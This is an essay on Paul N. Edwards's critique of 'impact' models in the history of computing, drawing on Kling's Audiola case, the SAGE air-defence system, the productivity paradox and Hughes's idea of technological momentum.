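# Paul N. Edwards's critique of "impact" models in the history of computing

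## What is an "impact" model, and why did Edwards object to it?

Paul N. Edwards, a historian of computing and of climate science, published the chapter "From 'Impact' to Social Process: Computers in Society and Culture" in the mid-1990s. He objected to the "impact" model, in which many writers treat the computer as a force that arrives from outside society and changes it. A number of sociologists and computer scientists objected to it too. These critics wanted to know who pays for computers, who designs, buys and repairs them, who works around them when they fail, and how all that activity produces the consequences.

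Edwards earned a bachelor's degree in language and mind from Wesleyan University and, in 1988, a doctorate in History of Consciousness from the University of California, Santa Cruz. According to his curriculum vitae, he taught at Cornell and Stanford, worked at the University of Michigan from 1999, and returned to Stanford in 2017 as a fellow in international security. His books include *The Closed World* (1996), on computers and political language in Cold War America, and *A Vast Machine* (2010), on the computer models and data behind climate science.

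### The impact model

An impact model is an account in which a technology arrives from outside society and causes changes that people can only prepare for or adapt to. In *We Have Never Been Digital*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, the historian Thomas Haigh says the word "impact" evokes a bulky asteroid heading for a swamp full of grazing dinosaurs. The dinosaurs had no part in making the asteroid and can do nothing to stop it.

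Haigh traces this way of writing about computers back to the first book on electronic computers for a broad audience, Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains* (1949). Berkeley foresaw autonomous lawnmowers, automated translation and machine dictation, and asked what he would do when a robot made his skills worthless. Four years later W. B. Worthington, a business systems specialist at Hughes Aircraft, told a meeting of his peers that the coming changes would go far beyond those brought by printing. Although no American company had yet used a computer for administrative work, he urged firms to start at once, because the first in each industry to computerise would "run rings around his competition". Worthington soon left his job to work as a consultant on the electronic future. Hundreds of companies rushed to computerise, but their machines needed more staff, took longer to get running and were less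 flexible than the companies had expected.

People talked the same way again about the microcomputer in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and about the World Wide Web in the 1990s. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, predicted cuff links that would exchange data by satellite. He was then on the board of Motorola, which put billions of dollars into a satellite phone network that collapsed within months of its launch in 1998.

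Much of what Berkeley foresaw now exists, and his book has a chapter on how society might control thinking machines, which fits badly with comparing the computer to an asteroid. Haigh's complaint is that talk of a coming revolution helped cause computerisation, and a story that begins with the machine's arrival leaves this out. Companies bought computers in the 1950s before anyone had shown that they would pay, partly because people like Worthington told them that latecomers would lose. Haigh borrows the term "rupture talk" from the historian Gabrielle Hecht for claims that a new technology will free humanity from its history. Such claims also give the people who make them a reason to ignore precedent, which often suggests that change will be slower and more uneven than they promise.

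### Effects without determinism

Technological determinism makes a larger claim than an impact model does. It holds that technology develops by its own logic and that this development fixes the course of social change. An impact model may concern only one machine in one office, and it usually leaves open where the machine came from. A writer can adopt one out of habit, without holding any theory of history.

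A person can study a technology's effects without taking either position. Brey (2005) gives the example of the birth control pill. Two people may agree that sexual liberation and greater freedoms for women accompanied the spread of the pill, and even that these changes would not have happened without it, but still disagree seriously about the part the pill played. If the changes would not have happened without the pill, then it was necessary, but the people who campaigned for it, prescribed it and took it may also have played a part. A determinist has to make the stronger claim that the pill was sufficient, so that once it existed the changes had to follow.

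The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman tested that stronger claim on a much older case, the historian Lynn White's argument that the stirrup gave rise to feudal society. Stirrups let a rider strike hard without falling off, which made mounted combat far more effective. But fighting this way was expensive, since it required war horses, armour and long training, and White argued that society reorganised itself to support an elite of warriors with land. In the *Introductory essay* to the second edition of their collection *The Social Shaping of Technology*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) reply that this may hold for the Franks, but that the stirrup had no such effect in England before the Norman Conquest. Explaining the Frankish case also requires taking into account the decline of European trade, which made land the only reliable source of wealth, and the chance to seize land and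 hand it out to knights.

MacKenzie and Wajcman reject only part of determinism. They accept as partly true its theory of society, that technology matters to how people live together, but reject its theory of technology, in which technical change is an independent factor acting on society from outside. They had made the same point in the first edition of their collection, in 1985, when they said it was reasonable for social scientists to study the effects of technology but asked what had shaped the technology that was having those effects.

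A determinist can answer that earlier technology shapes new technology. After the Second World War, for example, both American and Soviet engineers developed their ballistic missiles from the German V-2. MacKenzie and Wajcman agree that new technology depends on old, but deny that this determines how it develops. Engineers can use an existing design in more than one way, and their choice depends on the problems they want to solve.

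They worry about this mistake for political reasons. If people think technology changes on its own, they focus on "how to adapt to technological change, not on how to shape it", and they stop publicly debating a large part of how they live.

### Kling's objection to impact questions

Rob Kling, a researcher on computing in organisations, reached a similar objection through fieldwork. In *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?*, Kling (1999) recalled that researchers in the 1970s and 1980s often posed "deterministic impact questions", such as whether computers would improve or degrade the quality of work, and whether they would make organisations more or less centralised. For work, the answer was "sometimes X, and sometimes Y". Clerks fared worse on average than professionals, and some secretaries did better than the workers, mostly women, who processed transactions in the back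 rooms of banks and insurance companies. Kling attributed much of the difference to the power each occupation had. On centralisation, some studies found that organisations centralised with the new systems, and others found that they decentralised.

This evidence is weaker against determinism than it may look. "Sometimes X, and sometimes Y" might only mean that nobody has yet found the variable that separates the cases, and occupational power looks like such a variable. Kling was asking for variables of this kind. In response to the claim that the Web will give the public better information, he wanted to know when, under what conditions, for whom and for what purpose. His evidence does rule out predicting a computer's effects from the machine alone, because occupational power is a fact about the workplace.

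Edwards's best illustration is the consulting firm Price Waterhouse, which in 1989 bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes, a program for sharing messages and documents. The firm's head of information systems hoped that consultants in different cities would use it to share what they knew, and thought it was so powerful that it would need no promotion. The technical staff and the tax advisers in Washington readily adopted it, but the junior consultants, who made up most of the intended users, largely ignored it.

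Kling explains this by the way the firm paid and promoted people. Junior consultants had to bill nearly all their hours to clients, at about $150 an hour in 1991, and the firm gave them no account to which they could charge training. Learning Notes took 20 to 30 hours, so a junior who wanted to learn it had to find a client willing to pay $3,000 to $4,500 for the training. Firms of this type also dismissed about half of their juniors at each of the first few promotion reviews. Partners had secure jobs, so they were freer to experiment, and they used Notes somewhat more. Because all these groups had the same software, an impact model would have to predict the same effect for each of them.

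### One inventory system, described twice

Kling had worked out the approach much earlier with the computer scientist Walt Scacchi. *The Web of Computing* (Kling and Scacchi 1982) contrasts two ways of analysing a computer system. An analyst with a "discrete-entity" model treats the system as a separate piece of equipment with known capabilities, costs and benefits. This analyst assumes that skilled staff and money will be available when needed, and infers social effects directly from technical features, for example that faster data will mean faster decisions. An analyst with a "web" model also considers the people who run the equipment and feed it data, the other work that competes for it, and the earlier decisions that limit what anyone can now do with it. The discrete-entity model is in effect the impact model applied to a single organisation.

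They illustrate the contrast with "Audiola", an audio equipment manufacturer with 500 employees and annual sales of $60 million. In the early 1970s Japanese competitors were undercutting it. Materials made up about 60% of its costs, and its inventory of 12,000 parts was too large to control well by hand. In 1974 its senior industrial engineer found that Datacrunch, which made the firm's minicomputer, sold an inventory program called TRACKER. Audiola installed it over four months in 1975, after a full stock count and a series of week-long seminars for key staff. Within a year the accuracy of the inventory records rose from 80% to 94%, the value of stock on hand fell by 20%, the firm cut five clerical jobs, and TRACKER had paid for itself. In 1976 the firm added terminals and a bigger machine, and in 1977 its programmers rewrote TRACKER in Datacrunch's database language, DATAMAZE, so that staff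 could produce new reports more easily. The engineer who had found TRACKER became a vice president.

The discrete-entity model fits events well up to this point. A better tool replaced a worse one, more tools added capabilities, and the benefits appeared in the accounts. By the same logic, Audiola should have had better control of its production by 1979 than ever before.

Audiola was in worse shape. Profits had fallen, labour now made up 60% of product costs, and the new senior engineer wanted to extend TRACKER to follow each job across the factory floor. Several people who understood the system had left, some for better jobs that their experience with it had helped them get. Overworked purchasing staff put off updating the delivery times in the database, so orders went out too early or too late. The firm could spare one programmer for the extension. He had no documentation, and Datacrunch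 was such a minor vendor that new programmers needed 6 to 18 months to learn its equipment. Audiola could not easily hire a better programmer because it paid programmers on the same scale as audio engineers, although programmers were much scarcer.

The computer was overloaded. New product lines had doubled the inventory to 24,000 items, and TRACKER had to wait behind the payroll and engineering analyses that Audiola sold to other firms. The engineers' graphics also helped impress investors, whose money Audiola needed for its new video products. A larger machine would have cost about $300,000, plus $400,000 for reprogramming. When the new reports on jobs in progress turned out to be wrong, the production controllers went back to scheduling by hand, which gave staff even less reason to enter accurate data.

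A discrete-entity analyst can describe all this as "people problems" and poor planning. Kling and Scacchi agree, but think this description misses the main point. The move to DATAMAZE was sensible in 1977 if one assumed that the firm would have programmers who knew the language and a machine with spare capacity. By 1979 it had neither, and the earlier choice had become a burden. Audiola was also short of cash, so it put programs that brought in money ahead of one that saved money, a choice that looks foolish without that context. To find the edges of such a system, Kling and Scacchi suggest asking who would have to attend a meeting to fix a list of missing parts that came out three days late and full of errors. Purchasing, receiving, the stockroom, the data-entry clerks, the programmer and the machine's operator would all have some reason to attend, and "the computer" that produced the list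 includes all of them.

Such an arrangement is usually called a sociotechnical system, which consists of machines together with the people, skills, organisations and money that make them work. In *Sociotechnical approaches to the study of Information Systems*, Sawyer and Jarrahi (2013) identify the premise of this kind of research as the "mutual constitution" of people and technologies.

Kling and Scacchi assembled the fictional firm Audiola from several organisations and gave it more troubles than any real firm they had studied. They state that it cannot test either model. They also concede that the web approach is cumbersome, because the analyst must collect far more information. In *Behind the Terminal*, Kling (1993) later called both models "ideal constructs" and reduced the web analyst's job to examining three things: the relations between the people who can influence a system, the infrastructure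 available to support it, and the history of commitments behind it.

Interviews in companies give a more mixed picture. Kimble and McLoughlin's *Computer based Information Systems and Managers' Work* drew on interviews with 65 managers in eight firms that had installed integrated information systems. At a chemicals manufacturer, production staff had been the heroes of the company, while the warehouse was a place for its less able workers. Then the firm introduced a planning system that let the warehouse release materials only if they matched the production schedule exactly. The directors could now see the production department's careless record-keeping, and the department lost much of its authority. That looks very like an impact, and several managers admitted that they had not foreseen it. But the purchasing director also explained that the company had chosen the system partly to force responsibility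 down the management line.

At a telecommunications company, the influence ran the other way. Senior managers rarely touched the terminals and had junior colleagues bring them printouts. Some managers in the study saw using a keyboard as typists' work. Senior managers often hoped the new systems would let them remove layers of middle management, but their own habits kept those layers necessary.

Kimble and McLoughlin conclude that a model in which social values have an impact on technology is no better than one in which technology has an impact on society, since critics can call both deterministic. They prefer a model in which technology and society shape each other over time, and the result at any moment affects what happens next. In this social-process account, the people and institutions that fund, build, buy, maintain and use a technology work out its form, uses and consequences over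 time. Kimble and McLoughlin acknowledge that their model cannot predict an outcome in the way that a deterministic one can.

### Edwards's chapter

Edwards's chapter appeared in the *Handbook of Science and Technology Studies*, which Sheila Jasanoff, one of the editors, describes in *STS and Interdisciplinarity* as the first handbook of the field with the official sponsorship of the Society for Social Studies of Science. Scholars usually date the volume to 1995, but Edwards's curriculum vitae gives 1994, and the bookseller Schweitzer lists the first edition under October 1994. The chapter is in the part called "Constructing Technology", next to Wiebe Bijker's survey of sociohistorical technology studies.

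The chapter has no open edition, so its argument is hard to document. Pablo Kreimer's Spanish-language review of the *Handbook of Science and Technology Studies* describes it in a single clause, as concerning the social process of introducing computing, as against theories of "impact". He names it and Bijker's survey as the exceptions in a part of the book that he criticizes for otherwise treating technology only indirectly. His description makes clear enough what Edwards opposed and what he proposed instead, but it doesn't include Edwards's reasoning or the cases he used. MacKenzie, Wajcman and Kling opposed the same theories, but that isn't enough to attribute their reasoning to Edwards. He does seem to have known Kling's work at first hand, since Kling (2000) thanks a Paul Edwards, presumably the historian, for conversations about social informatics.

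Edwards's other writing shows at least that he considered computers important, even though he objected to impact models. In *Cyberpunks in Cyberspace* (1995), he begins by granting that computers confer a kind of power by turning sophisticated techniques into everyday tools, then writes that their significance "extends far beyond this practical capacity". He gave a more direct reason for his objection in a short 2001 essay, where he attributed the success or failure of a technology more often to social conditions than to what the technology can do.

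## What should historians study instead, and do the cases bear it out?

Edwards set out what he wanted from historians of computing in *Making History* (2001), a short essay he called his "personal manifesto". At the time, he wrote, a visitor could browse a library's whole shelf on the subject in an hour or two. Until the 1990s, computer professionals had written most of the books, usually memoirs about the invention of one machine or the early years of one company. Such histories explain how a machine came to exist but not what happened afterwards, which makes it easy to assume that the rest followed automatically.

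### Three purposes and a hidden theory

Edwards gives historical writing three purposes: description, analysis and evaluation. Description means getting the facts straight and telling them well, and much history does only this. Analysis means working out why events happened as they did. Evaluation means asking who behaved well or badly, and who gained or lost. For example, IBM won most of its 1960s antitrust cases, but a historian who reports the verdicts still has to ask whether the courts judged the company's conduct correctly or whether its vast resources won the cases.

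Edwards's case for analysis depends on the claim that "all stories contain implicit causal theories". Even a writer who only means to narrate must choose where to begin and whom to follow, and both choices imply a view of what caused what. He illustrates this with two books about the Arpanet, the Internet's forerunner, which the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, funded from the late 1960s. Katie Hafner and Matthew Lyon tell the story chiefly through the network's inventors, while Janet Abbate tells it through the goals of ARPA, the Defense Department and the bodies that set technical standards.

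The historian Roy Rosenzweig compared several such histories in his essay *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*. Hafner and Lyon begin with BBN, the consulting firm that won the contract to build the network. BBN had suggested their book and helped pay for it. They then turn to Bob Taylor, an ARPA official who in 1966 was tired of using three terminals, each with its own commands, to reach three computers. His boss gave him a million dollars to connect them. Other writers begin with Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation engineer who wanted a network that would survive a nuclear attack, and this opening makes the Arpanet look like a product of the Cold War. Abbate's dissertation adds a later contest, in which European telecommunications companies backed a rival standard and the Defense Department's support helped the American one win.

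These accounts agree on most of the facts. Taylor did want to share expensive machines, and Rosenzweig argues that the Pentagon paid because it expected military benefits. The authors differ over which fact mattered most, and readers can dispute that judgement only if they can see it. Edwards's point applies equally to an impact story, which makes the machine the first cause by opening with its arrival. He does not draw that connection in the essay, and he had no objection to the word "impact", since he writes that the merging of media into digital form "will have major social impacts".

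### What the principles ask for

Edwards then lists principles for choosing what to study. The first is to "think outside the box", meaning the box that holds the computer's components. Hardware can do nothing without software, trained people and an organisation around them, so a historian of a payroll computer would want the training manuals and job descriptions as well as the circuit diagrams. Kling and Scacchi had followed the same rule when they traced everyone who would have to help fix a faulty inventory report.

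Maintenance needs separate attention because the people who sold computers tended to hide it. Advertisements often showed one operator, usually a woman, replacing whole ranks of employees. Edwards wants historians to count the operators, technicians and junior programmers who kept the machines running, and what they cost. He also wants them to study the work of turning information about the world into digital data. To build databases for climate research, people manually digitised hundreds of thousands of hand-drawn weather maps. A historian who takes those databases as given misses both the labour and the decisions about what was worth digitising.

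Edwards includes operating systems such as Unix and Windows under infrastructure, a subject on which he later developed a fuller theory. The historian's task with such systems is to find out when other products and professions began to rely on them and how they became standard.

The most demanding principle is to think counterfactually. Edwards asks how computers might have developed without the Cold War, or if the American government had spent the money it put into digital research from 1945 to 1955 on general-purpose analog machines, which represent quantities by physical magnitudes such as voltages. He concedes that nobody can know the answers and that writing about counterfactuals "rarely works", but he values the exercise because it helps historians judge how much each cause mattered. A social-process account needs it as much as an impact model does, because showing that people made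 choices at every stage does not show that other choices would have led to a different outcome.

A case can show whether a historian who follows these principles finds causes that a history of the hardware would miss, but no single case could refute the principles, since every computer has someone who maintains it.

### SAGE: a computer in search of a problem

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the American air-defence system of the late 1950s. Radars sent data to computers in more than 20 centres, where Air Force staff tracked aircraft and directed interceptors towards any that looked hostile. Edwards wrote a chapter on SAGE in *The Closed World* and discussed it again in a lecture, transcribed in the Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998).

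Edwards begins in 1944, when the Navy asked MIT for a computer to control a flight simulator that could imitate any aeroplane. Jay Forrester, the graduate student in charge, spent about a year on an analog machine. It was too slow, because a simulator has to respond as the pilot moves the stick. Around 1946, after hearing about ENIAC and other digital projects, he switched to a digital design. Everett writes in *The Whirlwind I computer* that from about the beginning of 1947 most of the effort went into the digital machine, Whirlwind, and that the project's main interest had always been real-time simulation and control. Nearly all other digital computers of the period were calculators for scientists. They typically cost between $100,000 and $500,000, while Whirlwind cost about $5 million.

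The Office of Naval Research, which was funding the project, lost patience. MIT requested $1.5 million for fiscal year 1949, about 80% of the office's mathematics budget, while various agencies were already funding 13 other digital computers. Forrester looked for new sponsors and new reasons to build the machine. By 1948 his group had a 15-year, $2 billion plan for using computers in military operations, from logistics to missile guidance. The Navy was nevertheless considering cutting the project's funding by about 90% when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

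Even then the Air Force did not want a computerised defence. It planned to destroy Soviet bombers before they took off. The best defence on record, in the Battle of Britain, had shot down about 10% of the attackers, and it would be a catastrophe if even half a dozen nuclear bombers got through. According to Noble, in *SAGE System*, President Truman overrode the Air Force's objections and approved the study that recommended SAGE. Frightened civilians were also demanding protection. The Air Force recruited as many as 305,000 volunteers to watch the sky with binoculars, but the volunteers reported so many birds and civilian planes that commanders ignored them. Edwards thinks the programme's real purpose was public relations.

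The Air Force had meanwhile given the problem to George Valley, an MIT professor, who heard about Whirlwind, read Forrester's reports and adopted the machine. Rozee (2015) notes in *The Air Force Goes Digital* that large parts of the Air Force preferred ADIS, an analog update of the existing radar defences that the University of Michigan was developing. Edwards calls what happened next "mutual orientation": the engineers taught the Air Force what digital computers might do, and the Air Force used its money to direct the engineers towards air defence.

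### What the money changed

Whirlwind's designers had chosen real-time operation for the flight simulator, so air defence cannot explain the choice. But air defence made reliability far more important, because the system had to run all day, every day. The engineers paired the computers so that one could take over from the other, and Edwards puts the resulting downtime at one to ten hours a year, when most computers were out of service for weeks. They also made advances in sending digital data over telephone lines. IBM received about $500 million to build 56 of the computers, its largest contract of the decade. By building them, the company learned how to make magnetic core memory, a fast and reliable way of storing data that Forrester had helped to invent.

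Much of SAGE's history happened outside the computer itself, as Edwards's first principle suggests. James Wong, a SAGE programmer who also spoke at the Computer Museum History Center, recalled that RAND won the programming work because it employed about 25 of the country's roughly 200 experienced programmers. The specifications were vague, and because they were secret, the programmers had trouble getting them. One contractor built the transmitter for the data link to the interceptors, and another built the receiver. They agreed on how many bits each message needed but not on which bit came first, so one of them had to redesign its equipment. The first site needed 70 programmers to install the system, and later sites needed 15. Wong estimated that the company RAND set up for the work trained more than 2,000 programmers, many of whom went on to jobs elsewhere in the industry. SAGE may have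 influenced civilian computing as much through these programmers as through its hardware.

SAGE also changed the Air Force, which had resisted computers but became their leading advocate within the military. Volmar (2018), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, counts nearly two dozen command-and-control systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, most of them descended in some way from SAGE. Edwards makes a larger claim in *The Closed World*, that computers helped to sustain a way of thinking in which the United States could manage the whole world from a control room. Rosenzweig highlights Edwards's account of Igloo White, an operation that cost nearly $1 billion a year between 1967 and 1972. Sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos fed data to computers in Thailand, which guided bombers to their targets. The Vietcong fooled the sensors with bags of urine and recordings of trucks.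 The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a year than the American embassy believed existed in all of North Vietnam.

### Did SAGE work?

Edwards thinks SAGE probably would not have worked as an air defence. An enemy could easily have jammed its radars, and he says that many of its tests were "fudged". By the time the last centres opened, the main threat came from missiles, which SAGE could not stop. Les Earnest, an engineer who had worked on the system, was harsher. In his first week he asked a colleague what happened if the enemy jammed the radar, and the colleague said, "Well, we shut down." By his account, MIT had advised burying the centres, but the Pentagon put them in concrete blockhouses to save money. The Air Force then built many of them on bomber bases, which had the best officers' clubs but were the first places the Soviet Union would attack. Earnest was remembering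 events some 40 years old, and no war ever tested his claims or the system. But the siting left the centres vulnerable however well the computers worked, and it was chosen to save money and keep officers comfortable.

Edwards argues that SAGE "worked" in other ways, by helping to build the computer industry and by giving people the impression that someone was defending them. The contracts are good evidence for the first claim. The second needs evidence of what people believed, and not everyone was convinced. Rosenzweig points out that the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) made the idea of controlling nuclear war look absurd.

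Rosenzweig also complains that Edwards never clearly explains how computing would differ today without Cold War money, and asks whether we would have analog computers on our desks, or none at all. Five years after *The Closed World*, Edwards listed almost the same question among his counterfactuals without answering it. The history of SAGE partly answers it. ADIS shows that the Air Force could have chosen an analog air-defence system. The 13 other projects suggest that digital computers would have existed anyway, although the government was paying for those projects too. Without the Soviet bomb, large networks of computers working in real time would probably have come later, and IBM would have had a weaker start. That would be a substantial effect on the pace and direction of computing, but it is far from enough to show that the Cold War is why computers are digital.

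An impact model explains this case less well. It fits the Air Force's conversion, since a new machine did change an organisation that had not wanted it, but it cannot explain why this machine reached the Air Force at all. That depended on a failing naval project, a frightened public and a professor who happened to hear about Whirlwind.

### Office computers and the missing payoff

Businesses couldn't justify computers by the Soviet nuclear threat, as the military could, so costs and savings should have mattered more to them. In *Making History*, Edwards cites the historian James Cortada and the psychologist Thomas Landauer to suggest that companies may have committed themselves to computers in the 1950s and 1960s after misjudging their cost-effectiveness, or without assessing it at all.

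In *Information Technology and the Productivity Paradox*, the sociologist Paul Attewell (1994) reviews the evidence on what companies gained from spending on computers. He reports that American businesses spent about $154 billion on hardware, software and computer services in 1990, but researchers repeatedly failed to find a matching rise in productivity, the ratio of what a firm produces to the labour, capital and materials it uses. This mismatch is called the productivity paradox. The economist Stephen Roach found that white-collar productivity in services was no higher in 1987 than in the mid-1960s. Gary Loveman examined 60 large manufacturing units in the United States and Europe, and most of his models showed no gain from computer spending.

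Some results were more favourable. Paul Osterman found that clerical employment fell by 1.8% for every 10% increase in an industry's stock of computers, after allowing for changes in output. Other critics distrusted the government's figures, especially for services, where output is hard to count. Attewell took these doubts seriously but thought the shortfall was real, because it also appeared in firm-level studies that did not use government data.

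Most of this research covers the 1970s and 1980s, after the purchases that Edwards had in mind. Richard Franke's study of banking and insurance from 1958 to 1983 comes closest to the period of those purchases. He found that labour productivity rose modestly, but by 1983 output per unit of capital had fallen to 22% of its 1957 peak. Timothy Bresnahan studied financial services over almost the same years and concluded that mainframes were worth at least 1.5 to 2 times what firms had spent on them, assuming that firms' willingness to pay reflected the value they received. Attewell objects that a firm buying a new and complicated technology may be acting on hope. Bresnahan assumes what Edwards's claim disputes, so his result cannot count against it.

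### Where the gains went

Attewell's own survey shows most clearly how computers could speed up a firm's work without saving much labour. Managers in the New York area reported on 489 uses of computers, such as processing orders or analysing loan risks. On average, output per worker rose by 78% over the previous technology, and the volume of work rose by 76%. The firms used nearly all the extra speed to do more of the same kind of work, so a task that had needed 100 people would still need about 99 (1.76 divided by 1.78).

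Attewell traces the losses to several levels of the organisation. Individuals used the time they saved to polish their work. In one experiment, writers using word processors made nearly five times as many changes as people writing by hand, but their documents were no better. Staff kept having to learn new software, since the average program in his sample was three or four years old. Executives wanted more figures and hired people to produce and study them. The number of managers in the United States rose from 7.3 million in 1972 to 14.2 million in 1988, though Attewell attributes only part of that growth to computers.

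Competition also absorbed gains from computing. American Hospital Supply put ordering terminals in its customers' purchasing departments, and between 1974 and 1984 its sales grew from $915 million to $3.4 billion, but its operating expenses stayed at 25% of sales. The company grew richer without becoming more efficient, partly by taking business from rivals. Banks installed cash machines because other banks had them, then found it hard to charge customers for using them. When hospitals began to bill by computer, they sent so many duplicate bills that insurers had to computerise to catch them.

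These findings support Edwards's advice about where to look better than they support his claim about bad assessments. A bank that installs cash machines to avoid losing customers may have calculated its costs correctly. Productivity can be low across an industry even when every firm in it makes sensible decisions. Roach's remark that companies could not tell from their internal measurements whether their investments were paying off is closer to what Edwards suggested, but it concerns the 1980s.

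### After 1995

American productivity growth then picked up. Output per hour grew by roughly 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, and by 2.5% to 3% a year over about the next ten years, before slowing again. Many economists attributed much of the increase to computers, both because people used them at work and because the factories that made them rapidly became more productive.

The rise counts against anyone who took the paradox to mean that computers would never raise productivity, and against part of Attewell's argument. He saw no reason to think that the burden of constant retraining would ease. Franke had called the paradox a transitional phenomenon and expected improvement in later decades, a forecast that proved more accurate, at least for a while.

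Whether the delay of three or four decades counts against the impact model depends on its cause. If firms were only waiting for cheaper and better machines, the model still holds and the effect was simply late. If they first had to reorganise their work, the timing depended on what the firms did. The national figures cannot separate these two explanations, because machines and working practices changed together.

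Comparisons between firms with similar machines would be more informative, and Attewell describes a few early attempts. Peter Weill found that valve manufacturers did better when they spent on computers for routine transactions such as order entry, but that other computer spending brought no general improvement. This suggests that how firms used computers mattered more than how much equipment they had. Several researchers proposed that computers help well-run firms and harm badly run ones, which would produce an average effect near zero. Loveman looked for this split in his sample and did not find it. The social explanation of the delay is plausible, but these studies do not establish it. The slowdown after the mid-2000s is hard for both sides to explain, since firms kept their computers and presumably what they had learned about using them.

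### From the computer to the digital

Nathan Ensmenger, a historian at Indiana University, took up much of this programme. In *The Digital Construction of Technology* (2012) he argues that firms often computerised to centralise control, to advance someone's career or to look modern. This explanation improves on Edwards's suggestion about false assessments, because a manager who wants control may care little whether the machine saves money.

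Ensmenger focuses on software. To computerise an accounting department, a firm had to study its existing procedures, reorganise its staff and train them, and writing the code generally took no more than a third of the total effort. As much as two-thirds of the cost came after the system was running. Edwards had asked historians to count the people who repaired broken machines. Ensmenger shows that a program can need constant work even when nothing has broken, because tax rules, company policies and other programs change around it.

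Ensmenger also proposes that historians study "digitization" rather than "computerization". For Edwards, digitization was chiefly the work of converting things into data, but Ensmenger is more interested in what people can do with the data afterwards. An MP3 file captures less of the original sound than an analog recording can, but people can easily copy, send and alter it. The broader term lets historians include phones, cameras and film studios, which a history of computers tends to leave out. He thinks historians need this wider scope because if they avoid the large changes everyone else is discussing, other people will explain those changes without them.

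This brings Ensmenger closer to the language that Edwards distrusted. He writes that the computer has a "transformative power", and that the growth of digital networks and devices makes the pressure to digitise almost impossible to resist. This pressure comes from all the other equipment that people have already bought and connected, and it grows as they add more, so he is not claiming that digital technology had to win.

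## How far can technology still shape society on this view?

A historian who gives up the impact model still has to explain cases like the Air Force's conversion to computers. In *An Archive for the Future*, an interview with Alexander Monea (Monea and Edwards 2016), Edwards said that historians of technology do not want to be determinists, "and yet they want to acknowledge the fact that technology has shaping effects". He thought they had always faced this problem.

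### Momentum

Edwards and Monea discuss the work of Thomas Hughes, a historian who wrote mainly about electric power systems. Hughes used the term technological momentum for the growing difficulty of changing a large system once much else depends on it. While a system is small, its builders can redesign it fairly easily. As customers, suppliers and other machines connect to it, people find it hard to stop using the system or even to stop its growth. Edwards compares this to a moving billiard ball, which can still be knocked off course but is harder to deflect the heavier it is.

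Momentum allows a historian to say that a technology shapes society without saying that it had to. A young power grid mostly reflects the choices of the people who build it. A generation later, factories and households are organized around it, and it limits people who had no part in the original choices. This pressure comes from money already spent and habits already formed, whereas a determinist would attribute it to the technology's own logic. But momentum explains nothing if the only evidence for it is that the system survived. A historian needs separate evidence, such as how hard it would have been for users to switch.

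Edwards likes Hughes's concept of momentum, but he would explain differently what keeps a system going. Critics often called Hughes elitist because he wrote about inventors and entrepreneurs and had little interest in labour or maintenance. Edwards considers maintenance central, and describes it as "a lot of grunt work by people who mostly aren't acknowledged". The billiard ball is a poor comparison because it rolls on until something stops it, whereas a power grid or a payroll system soon fails if people stop working on it. Part of what looks like a machine's momentum is therefore the continuing work of paid staff.

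Edwards also thinks that people can transform software much more easily than hardware or large physical systems. In the 1990s, after a major change to Windows or the Mac operating system, users had to get a new version of every program they owned from each producer separately. By 2016 they could click a single button instead, because software companies had worked out shared standards and techniques for coordinating their updates.

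That example shows how easily people can change software within a platform, but leaving the platform may be harder for the same reason, since so many companies have coordinated their work around it. Software can also be expensive to change. At Audiola, Kling and Scacchi's invented company, the reprogramming would have cost more than a larger computer. Edwards (2019) later pointed out in *Infrastructuration* that all infrastructures require their users to learn certain behaviours, which produce an inertia of their own once they become automatic. Staff may therefore keep working as they did before, even after their company replaces its software.

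A system's purposes may last longest. Edwards told Monea that the drone campaign under President Obama used the same techniques he had described in *The Closed World*, with satellites to monitor the globe and computers to control distant weapons. He thought it was "all there in SAGE in the 1950s", and that later engineers had improved the technology without really changing the concept. Hardly any of SAGE's equipment or code can have survived until Obama's presidency.

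Monea asked whether people could intervene at the points where separate networks join, which Edwards had called "gateways" in *A Vast Machine*. Edwards did not answer directly, but cited his colleague Michael Cohen, an organisation theorist, who had said that infrastructures are "complex adaptive systems". When one of their many parts changes, the others have to adapt. Edwards imagined a new shipping container that is legal on American roads but slightly too wide for European ones, so that everyone has to work out how to get it onto a truck. Such change comes in jerks, and nobody directs the whole of it. Unlike a billiard ball, a shipping network may be moving in several directions at once.

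### Near and far

An infrastructure is a system so widely relied on that people build other systems and habits on top of it. Edwards developed his theory of such systems in "Infrastructure and Modernity", a chapter in *Modernity and Technology*, edited by Thomas Misa, Philip Brey and Andrew Feenberg. He set out to examine them on scales of force, time and social organisation.

In another chapter of the collection, Brey (2003) summarises Edwards's view that modern societies differ from earlier ones in relying on infrastructures such as communications networks, energy supply and banking. A close-up study of a technology follows particular people, firms and agencies, but these deal with one another through infrastructures that the study may never mention. Brey concludes that close-up studies are more reliable for premodern societies than for modern ones, and that researchers should study infrastructures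 themselves on a large scale.

The scale of a history affects whether technology looks like a cause or a product. Brey reports Misa's warning that historians who write on a large scale tend to assume that people acted rationally and that events served some function, and so slip into determinism. Close-up studies find more accidents and variety. In a close-up history of SAGE, for example, the computer looks like a product of the people who found sponsors and uses for it. In a history of the sixty years from SAGE to the drones, the individuals drop out of sight, and one military system seems to lead to the next.

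Both versions can be true, depending on the scale, but a historian still has to explain how they connect. Brey argues that large structures limit what people can do without settling what they will do, and that researchers have to fill in the levels between the structure and the person. He cites Paul Rosen's attempt to explain why the design of mountain bikes kept changing. Rosen linked the changes to a broad shift in capitalism, around 1970, from standardised mass production to more flexible methods. To make the link, he also had to analyse the cycle industry and its advertising.

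Time and force are prominent in Edwards's later writing on climate. *The Anthropological Study of Infrastructure* (2016), a survey of work on the subject, draws on his chapter for the idea that being modern means living on several scales at once through infrastructures. Edwards (2025), in *Space, Time, Mass*, cites the chapter in describing infrastructure as a "techno-natural background" to modern life. Most infrastructure was designed for the twentieth-century climate, and increasingly extreme weather has begun to damage it. Roads and power lines ordinarily seem as permanent as the landscape, until a flood makes it plain that people built them and will have to pay to repair them.

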